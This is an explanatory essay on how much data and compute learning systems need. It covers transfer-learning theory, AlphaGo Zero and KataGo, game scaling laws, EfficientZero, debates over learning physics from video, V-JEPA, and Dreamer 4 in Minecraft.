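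This result improves on earlier bounds, which were looser by a factor that grew with the number of tasks. It also means that the size of a pretraining dataset is a poor guide to how well the dataset prepares a model for a task that relies on something uncommon.

### Moving a finished rule to a new population

So far the fruit has stayed the same while the people changed. A separate theory, due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues in 2006 and 2010, covers a learner that trains on one distribution of inputs and then has to work on another. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, summarise the bound, which has three terms:

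error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + D + λ

D is the distance between the domains, measured with the learner's list of rules. Any two rules on the list give different answers at some rate in each domain, and D is the largest gap between the two rates over all pairs of rules.

Suppose each rule on the list calls a papaya tasty if its softness is at or below some cut-off. On the old island, softness ranges from 0 to 0.5 and every papaya is tasty. On the new island, softness is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A rule with a cut-off of 0.5 and a rule with a cut-off of 1 agree about every papaya on the old island but disagree about half of those on the new one. D is therefore 0.5, and a learner that makes no mistakes on the old island may be wrong about half the papayas on the new one. The learner can estimate D without tasting the new papayas, because D depends only on their softness.

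The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule on the list can achieve across both domains. If people on one island like soft papayas and people on the other like hard ones, D can be zero while λ is large, because no single rule works in both places. The learner needs labels from the new island to discover this.

The bound is of little use for large networks. If a list is so flexible that two of its rules can agree throughout the old domain and disagree throughout the new one, D equals 1 and the bound allows any error. It also doesn't give the number of new samples needed to reduce the error. Fukuchi and colleagues consider existing theory of this kind insufficient for analysing pretrained models.

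### How transfer becomes negative

Suppose the learner in the ten-flavour example knows those flavours perfectly, but a new person also responds to an eleventh that nobody before them cared about. The eleventh flavour contributes 0.1 to the error, measured in units of the noise in each rating. A learner that uses only those ten flavours can never remove this contribution, so its error after m tastings is about 0.1 + 10/m. A learner that starts from scratch has an error of about 1,000/m.

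| Tastings by the new person | Error with the ten flavours frozen | Error from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | too few tastings to fit 1,000 weights |
| 5,000 | 0.102 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.1005 | 0.05 |

For a target error of 0.2, transfer cuts the samples needed from 5,000 to 100, a ratio of 0.02. But the learner with frozen flavours never reaches an error of 0.05, however many samples it gets. The earlier learning therefore helps greatly when data is scarce but becomes a handicap when there is plenty.

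Transfer can also do harm when the shared features are learned badly. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* notes that transfer may do worse than learning the new task from scratch when the squared error in the learned subspace is well above d/m, where d is the number of input dimensions and m is the number of examples from the new task. In practice, engineers can let the representation change during fine-tuning, which should allow the learner to pick up a feature the earlier tasks didn't teach. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* leaves this kind of fine-tuning to future work, so its guarantee doesn't cover the way many people adapt pretrained models.

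### Why more pretraining might reduce the data a new task needs

Most of these bounds add an error from pretraining to an error from the new task, roughly N^(−a) + m^(−b) for N pretraining samples and m samples from the new task. More pretraining data shrinks the first term but doesn't change b, so the second term falls at the same rate as m grows. However, experiments on language models suggest that larger pretrained models need less data for a new task. Fukuchi and colleagues looked for a condition that would explain this.

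One condition for transfer is caulkability, named after the sealing of gaps. It applies to a pretrained model split into a frozen feature extractor and a frozen head, which turns features into an answer. A new task is caulkable if some adapter from a given class, inserted between the two parts, reproduces the right answers to within a stated error. For example, a model may have learned from photographs which features indicate a bed. If the features of clip-art beds form the same shape, but rotated and shifted, the adapter only has to learn the rotation and shift, which takes far fewer samples than learning the shape.

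If the head is smooth enough and the noise well behaved, the error provably falls roughly as m^(−2s/(2s+1)), where m is the number of samples and s is larger when the required adapter is simpler. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples at s = 1/2, 1,000 at s = 1 and 320 at s = 2. So more pretraining improves the exponent if it simplifies the adapter.

The proof doesn't show that pretraining simplifies the adapter, and it doesn't provide a way to train a model so that it does. The supporting experiments are small. An image network with 68 million parameters adapted best to clip art with a one-layer adapter, while a similar network with 26 million needed a deeper one. A test that attached two sizes of vision network to a small language model gave results consistent with this. The theory also doesn't yet cover LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that makes small changes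 in many layers at once.

In June 2026 the same researchers supplied a training method in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*. For each candidate feature extractor, their algorithm estimates how complex a head each pretraining domain would need. It does this by looking for the point beyond which a more complex head changes the predictions by no more than noise could. It then picks the extractor whose worst domain needs the simplest head. The error on a new task falls approximately as

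(m/ln m)^(−β* + O(1/(ln N)^γ))

Here N is the number of samples per pretraining domain, β* is the best exponent that any available extractor could give, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is the first proof to cover the whole process from pretraining to the new task, but it guarantees only slow improvement as N grows. Even with γ = 1, halving the correction to the exponent requires squaring N. Starting from a thousand samples, the first halving takes a million and the second takes a trillion.

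The theorem assumes that the pretraining domains cover the domains of interest fairly evenly, that errors fall polynomially as heads grow more complex, and that the noise in the data is well behaved. The hardest assumption limits the size of the set of feature extractors in two ways, and nobody has yet found a concrete set that satisfies it. The theorem covers only the prediction of numerical values. In experiments, a penalty on the size of a network's weights improved four existing methods when they moved from one set of images to another. This is encouraging, but the penalty is much cruder than the algorithm in the proof.

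### The number nobody can look up

In the fruit example, transfer cut the tastings needed for a new person by 99 percent because the example assumed ten flavours. If it had assumed 500, a new person would need about 500 tastings instead of the 1,000 needed without transfer. Finding the flavours would take 500,000, so sharing would reduce the total number of tastings only after about a thousand people. The theorems hold in both cases, so they give no reason to expect 10 flavours rather than 500.

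For real domains, nobody can count the shared dimensions in advance. It is also unclear whether Go, everyday physics and human choice share the kind of representation these proofs require, or whether training a model on two of them would cover enough of what the third depends on.

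## Learning Go and other games from scratch

Researchers can measure how much data and computation a system needs to learn a domain from scratch, although nobody can count in advance how many features two real domains share. Board games give the clearest measurements. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game without human examples. Its network started from completely random play and received only the positions of the stones as input (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*).

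### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The network turns a position into two outputs, both useless at the start of training. One is a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at where to play. The other is an estimate of who will win.

Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. At every branch it follows the move with the highest value of

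V + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

This version comes from KataGo, a later Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). V is the average estimated result of the continuations tried so far after that move, and P is the network's first guess. N is the number of tries the search has made from the current position, n is how many of those tries went to this move, and c sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the program averages that estimate into V for every move on the path to that position.

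Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.1. After 100 tries, the search has followed A 80 times, with an average result of 0.40, and B four times, with an average of 0.55. With c = 1.1, A scores about 0.48 and B about 0.77, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, most of the later tries will go to B, and the program will usually play it.

The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then moves the network's first guesses towards the share of tries that each move received, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. In the example, the network learns to suggest B before the search begins. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

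In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang explains why training on the search's moves teaches a network more than wins and losses alone. The search proposes an improvement to each move, even in a lost game, so there is no need to work out which of some 200 moves was the mistake. Jang adds that if the estimates of the winner are bad, the search can recommend worse moves than the network's first guess. Early on, the network mostly learns to judge positions near the end of a game, where the winner is fairly obvious, and the search gradually extends those judgements to earlier positions.

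### Millions of games against a professional's career

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. In *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that this took about eight years of thinking time at 0.4 seconds a move, with roughly thousandfold parallelism. The program then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on about 29 million games, also outperformed the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

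A professional who plays five games a day for 30 years plays about 55,000. At that rate, the three-day run used about 90 times as many games as a professional's career, and the 40-day run about 530 times as many. The comparison is rough. Professionals also study other people's games and work through variations they never play, which would raise their total. AlphaGo Zero also ended up much stronger than any professional, so it needed fewer games than this to match one.

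### The same strength for less computation

Later programs needed about as many games but far less compute. Wu trained KataGo on 4.2 million games, using about 27 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of DeepMind's method, even though ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years.

Some of the fiftyfold reduction in computation came from learning more from each hour of play. A finished game gives only one win-or-loss result, however carefully the program chose its moves. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, which lets it finish more games. It also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board at the end. After a loss, the errors in those predictions show which region the network misjudged.

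Wu removed six techniques or groups of techniques, one at a time, from two-day training runs. Leaving one out made training take 1.25 to 1.65 times as long, and the six factors multiply to about 9. Wu suspects this understates their value in longer runs. Two of the six rely on knowledge of Go, such as how territory makes up the score and which stones an opponent can trap. Together they account for a factor of about 2.6, so part of KataGo's efficiency comes from a better prior that a person supplied. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that such savings depend on the game, because the best division of compute between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

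The saving in computation also applies to reaching a fixed level of play, and stronger play can take much more. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's first run took 513 GPU-days and its later, stronger networks took over 15,000. Even the later networks had weaknesses that an opponent trained to find them could exploit.

In 2026 Jang rebuilt a strong Go program with the help of AI coding tools. In *AutoGo*, he reports that his best network wins 77 percent of its games against a recent KataGo release. He gives a preliminary estimate of 3,000 GPU-hours for training, on newer hardware, compared with 12,000 for KataGo's first run. On a podcast, he says that a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took DeepMind a team and millions of dollars. However, he doesn't list his run among those that started from scratch, and he advises others to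 begin with games played by experts or by an existing Go program. A network that begins with an existing program's games inherits some of what that program learned through its own computation.

### How strength and cost scale

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaGo Zero method to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Hex suits this experiment because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules, and because an existing program plays perfectly on boards this small.

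Jones measured strength with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Until play was perfect, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results from smaller boards predicted the compute needed on larger ones well. Training to perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours on one GPU.

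If the same factor of seven held up to 19×19, perfect play on that board would take the same GPU nearly 100,000 years. Yet Cazenave, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Polygames* that their program beat strong human players at 19×19 Hex. Beating people is far easier than playing perfectly, so a steep rise in the compute needed for perfect play is little guide to whether beating people is feasible.

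Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained networks of many sizes, six times each, and had them play one another. If two well-sized networks use training compute C₁ and C₂, the first one's expected score is

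1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α)

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Their estimate of α was 0.55 for both games, and they calculate about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data.

| Game | α | Score against an opponent with half the compute | Score against an opponent with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

The match between Connect Four and Pentago is striking because a player has at most seven moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex differs, but one possible reason is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider. Neumann and Gros also found that larger networks played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, so network size affects sample efficiency even without transfer from another domain.

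These curves don't hold for every board game. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), networks for checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, improved with size up to a point and then got worse. In both games, many lines of play lead to a fairly small set of endings, so these endings appear very often in the training data. The largest networks fitted them better but fitted the more important early positions worse.

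A program can also use more compute when it plays, by searching longer before each move. Jones found that on a 9×9 Hex board, ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much search without loss of strength. Training is done once but search is repeated on every move, so extra training makes more sense for a program that will play millions of games than for one that will play only a few.

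### Why Go is a favourable case

The exact rules of Go make a simulated game as good as a real one, and they also let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves without error. Every finished game has a definite winner. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are lost, but programs use stricter rules that a computer can score without anyone's agreement.

Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength at every stage, and a network can learn even from incompetent play. Jang says that 50,000 games of random moves on a 9×9 board are enough for a network to learn to judge fairly well who is winning.

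A program learning to negotiate rents would have none of Go's advantages. It could not calculate a landlord's reply to an offer, a single real negotiation might take days, and the two sides might disagree about who did well. Go therefore shows how much computation it can take to become very good at something whose rules are known, but not how much data is needed to discover the rules.

### What the second game cost

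DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In the results McAllester lists, it won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and lost none. AlphaZero examined 70,000 positions a second, compared with 80 million for Stockfish, so its network was evidently much better at picking positions worth examining.

AlphaZero used the same general algorithm for each game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one from random parameters. The chess network therefore gained nothing from the Go training, and it trained on tens of millions of games of self-play. DeepMind didn't attempt transfer between the games, so these results don't show that it is impossible.

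Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested transfer between games and variants in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, using networks that work at any board size because they are fully convolutional. They trained each network for 20 hours on one game or variant, then had it play a different one against a network that had trained on that game or variant for 20 hours.

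Networks moved to a larger board often worked with no further training, and some won every game. This is probably because games on small boards are faster, so those networks had completed more rounds of training in their 20 hours. Networks moved to a smaller board usually lost more than half their games. Most networks moved to a different game won almost no games. The main exception was the network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97 percent of its games of full shogi.

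The researchers then trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on the target game. Many ended up about as strong as the network trained only on the target, and some were stronger. Several were much weaker, an effect called negative transfer. This was especially true of networks moved to Hex from Diagonal Hex, a variant that looks almost identical but counts only diagonal connections. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the estimates of the winner may have transferred badly, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

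The experiment shows that earlier training can help, but it doesn't measure how much data it saves. By the end, the transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20. To calculate a transfer ratio, the researchers would have needed to count the games each network took to reach the same strength.

KataGo trains one network on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 at once, so there is no need to choose which size to train on first. Jang reports that judgements of who is winning carry over well between 9×9 and 19×19. This makes sense, since a bigger board adds no new pieces or rules. All of these networks learned only from games, so we can't tell from them whether a system with broader knowledge would need little data and computation to learn an unfamiliar game.

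### Thirteen thousand years or two hours

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate about 18 years' worth of human games. It then played about 13,300 years' worth against versions of itself to reach Grandmaster, the top league. This much play was practical because the game software can run many matches at once, faster than people play.

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave their program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play. The program isn't told the rules, so it trains a world model that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. It then runs a tree search inside this model, much as AlphaGo Zero did with the real rules. As the model improves, the program searches again from states in old recordings to produce better training targets.

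This kind of practice depends on the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the imagined results, and the bound grows with the model's errors. Early in training, and for recent recordings, the program therefore relies more on the rewards it actually received.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 across 26 games. More than half of its total score on this scale came from three games: Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix. The human player scored higher in 11 games: Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest. In Private Eye, the human scored 69,571 points and the program about 100. In Freeway, the program scored zero, the same as random play. Random moves earn almost nothing in these two games,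 so a program that starts from scratch gets little feedback to learn from, unlike in Go.

The reduction in data is still very large. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced the first EfficientZero, compares it with the earlier Atari system that trained on 200 million frames per game. EfficientZero used one 500th of the data and had a somewhat lower mean score (1.90 against 2.20) but a higher median (1.16 against 0.96). Each game again had its own network, so no knowledge carried over from other games. Better algorithms can therefore greatly reduce the data needed to master a first domain, even without transfer.

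### Do imagined games count as samples?

Wang and colleagues count only the program's actions in the real environment, which makes sense when real attempts are the main constraint. They cite a robot controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes. In their simulated control tasks, EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 states before each action, so 100,000 actions require 3.2 million predicted states, not counting the repeated searches of old recordings.

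Steven Byrnes argues that comparisons between AI and people should include the total number of games, both real and simulated. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to be real, because those were enough to learn the rules and it could have simulated the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the system learns. He also argues that a person who imagines a chess game mostly stops paying attention to the surroundings, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it. One reply is that people may run fast, unconscious simulations, but Byrnes finds this implausible, and no one has counted such simulations.

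An imagined game gives the model no new information about the world. The model is only computing consequences of what it has already learned, like checking subsets of switches in the parity problem. Self-play in Go adds no new information either. The rules determine the best move in every position, so someone with unlimited time could have deduced from the rules everything AlphaGo Zero learned from its 29 million games. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero used no real-world samples, only compute.

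AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games are still relevant to a comparison with people. A beginner who has read the rules of Go has the same information about the game that AlphaGo Zero had, and some beginners become professionals within a few tens of thousands of games. Unless people unconsciously play millions more in their heads, they must learn much more from each game, whether through a better learning algorithm or through what they knew before they started.

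## Learning physics from video

A beginner at Go can read the rules, but a baby has to infer everyday physics from how things behave. An AI system that learns from video must do the same. In theory, a perfect reasoner might need very little video, but real systems have used between a few days and more than a century of it.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, that physics can be learned from very little data. In the story, the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit (a 0 or a 1) per second. After about a month and a half, humanity has 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to form a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. By then, scientists have a good but incomplete theory of how objects in that universe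 move.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Newton's theory might rank higher, but Einstein's would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

The argument relies on a limit from information theory, which is that one observed bit can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At that rate, 1,000 bits could pick one rule out of 2^1000. The simplest guarantee in learning theory requires 70,000 random examples for the same number of rules.

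Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of about 2^(−L), so the program needs roughly L bits of evidence in its favour to become a leading candidate. Suppose general relativity takes 10,000 bits to write down. A colour webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain some 2,000 times as many bits as the theory. This makes the claim conceivable, but the comparison assumes that the bits in the frames carry information about gravity.

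### What a webcam can't show

In a 2023 reply, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that almost none of the data in a video helps a reasoner infer the laws of physics. The first few frames of a falling apple rule out a huge number of possible worlds. A reasoner might infer solid objects in three dimensions from the apple's slight rotation, and acceleration from three frames. After that, the returns diminish quickly, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera does.

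Newton's law holds that all masses attract each other, so two apples falling side by side should drift together. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, titotal calculates a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Starting from rest, each apple would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for this distance is about ten times smaller because of an error in the acceleration, which doesn't affect the argument.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, the movement is about a millionth of a pixel.

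A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over a vast number of videos might not remove this noise, because two neighbouring apples can change the airflow in a way that draws them together. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in the 18th century, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind, a setup that would not occur by accident.

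To a viewer who doesn't know about the Earth, apples that fall in parallel look like evidence against mutual attraction. Simpler explanations are that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that objects speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times farther away than anything in the picture. Even a viewer who accepted that such a body exists couldn't tell from the video how its pull changes with distance, because the Earth's gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million over a metre of height.

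titotal illustrates the post with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence would get from these to general relativity. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made by software that contains no such theory. A reasoner that knows nothing else can't exclude the possibility that its own video comes from a similar program.

### Considering a theory and establishing it

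The best defence of Yudkowsky is that he claimed less than titotal refutes. To consider a hypothesis is much easier than to establish it. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry that general relativity uses decades before Einstein needed it, so a reasoner that explores mathematics widely enough could have the theory on its list before it sees any apple. Bayes' rule shows what the video would then add:

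odds after the video = odds before × P(video | Einstein) / P(video | Newton)

For a falling apple, the two theories' predictions differ by around one part in a billion, so the fraction is practically 1 and the odds don't change. Relativity stays on the list with whatever weight it was given for its simplicity. On this reading, Yudkowsky's claim is probably true, but it is mostly about how many theories the reasoner can keep in mind. titotal mentions a similar reading and sets it aside, noting that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations without deducing them.

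A reasoner that is already considering both Newtonian gravity and general relativity can work out where their predictions differ and ask for observations there. The best-known cases are a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century and the slight bending of starlight near the sun. The reasoner would need few observations because it chose them well, but someone would still have to make them with a telescope.

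Computation is a separate obstacle. Yudkowsky describes Solomonoff induction as something one could do with infinite computing power, and the civilisation in his story spends ten years on each picture. A superintelligence might need less computation if it started with a prior well suited to finding gravity, but *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that such a prior is itself knowledge, which evolution, a designer or earlier learning had to supply.

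### Measuring a network's surprise

Real systems have aimed at something more modest, the everyday physics that babies pick up. Psychologists test babies by showing them two similar events, one of them impossible. In the impossible one, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. Babies tend to look longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected something else.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied this test to V-JEPA, a video network from Meta. During training, the program hides part of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into a representation, a set of numbers that summarises the scene, and a predictor estimates the representation of the hidden part. Because the network doesn't have to predict pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact position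 of every leaf on a tree. After training, the researchers have it predict the next frames of a new video and measure how far the prediction is from what happens. They count the network as correct if this error, its "surprise", is larger for the impossible video of a pair, so guessing would score 50 percent.

V-JEPA scored 98 percent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel-lab. A network that predicts pixels scored close to chance, as did two models that answer questions about videos in text, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. On a hidden set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online. It did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, but on GRASP it was no better than an untrained network at spotting impossible collisions or objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest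 that such interactions are rare in the training videos, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

The researchers also varied the amount of video. The full set of online tutorials lasts about 15 years, and the smallest sample they drew from it lasts 128 hours. Even with that sample, accuracy on IntPhys stayed above 70 percent for every property they considered, so less than a week of unique video was enough to learn part of everyday physics. But they kept the compute fixed. Each network processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the one with 128 hours went through its sample about 2,000 times.

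The content of the videos mattered more than their number. A network trained only on short clips of simple hand movements, about 168 hours in total, scored almost at chance.

### A harder test

IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark, has moving cameras, more natural obstructions and changing shadows. People get 96 percent of it right. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested four networks on it in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. One had trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of recordings from cameras worn by three young children. The researchers suspected that video from a child's viewpoint might teach physics better than internet videos.

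| Network | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | the same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 52% |

The last network was trained on over 13,000 times as much video as the one above it and did no better. The networks also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, but it gives no sign that more of the same video would help. Using video filmed from a child's view didn't help either. Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is a small part of what a child sees, and that the recordings leave out what the child was doing and feeling.

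The scoring method may understate what the networks have learned. Su and colleagues found that the surprise curves for possible and impossible videos were nearly identical, so a little noise can determine which has the higher average. Still, a network that had learned well how solid objects behave should show much more surprise when one vanishes. The 98 percent on IntPhys therefore seems to reflect physics that the network can apply only in simple scenes.

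### A million hours of watching and 62 hours of moving

Many researchers hope that a network could learn how the world behaves by training once on huge amounts of passive video. It would then need only a little data with recorded actions to learn how its own movements change things. This would be valuable because internet video is plentiful, while recordings of a robot together with its commands are scarce.

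In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this on robot arms. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video. Increasing the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by only one percentage point. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor learned to estimate the representation of the next frame from the current frame and an action, which is seven numbers that record the change in the hand's position, angle and grip.

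Someone supplies a picture of the goal. The program tries 800 possible actions inside the model and compares each predicted result with the goal. It then tries new actions similar to the best ones, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

The researchers ran the system in two laboratories absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot actions. Octo was pretrained on over a million robot recordings, then trained further on the whole collection that the 62 hours came from.

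| Task | V-JEPA 2 with 62 hours of robot video | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better at handling objects than Octo, despite having far less robot data. Each figure comes from only about 20 attempts, which may be why the robot seems better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one. The systems also differ in method as well as training data, since V-JEPA 2 plans ahead and Octo imitates demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how many robot hours the million hours of video saved.

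A large video collection isn't enough by itself. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to the robot data. In the one laboratory where they compared it with V-JEPA 2, Cosmos never managed to pick up and place an object, and it took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. People helped V-JEPA 2 by trying several camera positions until one worked and by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps for picking and placing.

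### Minecraft from recordings

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) measures more carefully how much action data a world model needs. The researchers trained versions of Dreamer 4's world model on the same 2,541 hours of recorded play from the video game Minecraft, but withheld the players' mouse and keyboard actions for different parts of the video. They then measured how well each version predicted the results of a given series of actions. On their scale, 0 percent is the accuracy of a model trained without any actions, and 100 percent is the accuracy of a model trained with all of them.

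| Hours with actions | Accuracy by pixel error | Accuracy by similarity of structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |
| 2,541 | 100% | 100% |

The model recovered most of the benefit with actions for just 4 percent of the video. This is probably because the video already shows what can happen next, such as a block breaking or a door opening. The model only has to learn from the actions which key leads to which outcome, and there are few keys.

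What the model learned about the controls also carried over to new surroundings. In another experiment, its training data included actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. It still reached 76 percent on the first measure and 80 percent on the second in two other regions, which have different blocks and colours. But the training data had to include video of those regions. A model trained only on the Overworld made poor predictions in the Nether, a region of lava and red rock.

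Predicting the game is easier than playing it well. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent inside the world model. This agent used all 2,541 hours of actions and practised only in imagined games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of hour-long real games and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one. Still, it was the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the game itself, and it far outperformed an earlier agent that had learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video.

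An older version of Dreamer learned by playing rather than from recordings. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent started from scratch and found diamonds within 100 million steps of play. That is about 1,400 hours at 20 steps a second, though these agents had a simpler way of breaking blocks. Recordings therefore didn't clearly reduce the hours of experience required. Their advantage is that an untrained agent doesn't have to act in the real environment, which matters more for a robot than for a game.

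### Do video generators learn rules or familiar scenes?

A world model can look convincing because it has learned the rules, or because it continues each scene the way similar scenes usually continued. To find out which, someone has to try something unusual inside the model. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside several Minecraft world models and attempt 16 tasks, such as building a small wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4, 5 in the large version of Oasis, and none in Lucid.

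Oasis failed at building because, after the player had placed a few blocks, it filled in large structures that nobody had built. In its training videos, a few blocks in a row were presumably often the start of a house, so it generated the rest of the house instead of following the player's actions. Dreamer 4 made this mistake far less, but its context covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

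### Accurate orbits without gravity

Physics itself is a stricter test, because researchers know the law that a model should find. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's force law.

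Researchers simulated planets in many solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it hadn't seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, though a network that had learned Newton's law would have needed few examples to get them right. The formula that best described the predicted forces made no physical sense, and it differed between groups of solar systems.

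To generalise this test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a model on many small made-up tasks and examine how it fills in the missing answers. Suppose each task assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible position on a game board. The researchers calculate two scores:

- the probability that the model gives the same answer to two inputs that represent the same position
- the probability that it gives different answers to two inputs that represent different positions

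A model that represents board positions should score high on both measures. Networks trained on Othello tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next. That is enough to predict a legal move, but it discards information that another task might require. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with higher scores did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on the underlying state. How well a model transfers therefore depends on what it learned in order to predict, which can't be determined from its accuracy on the original task.

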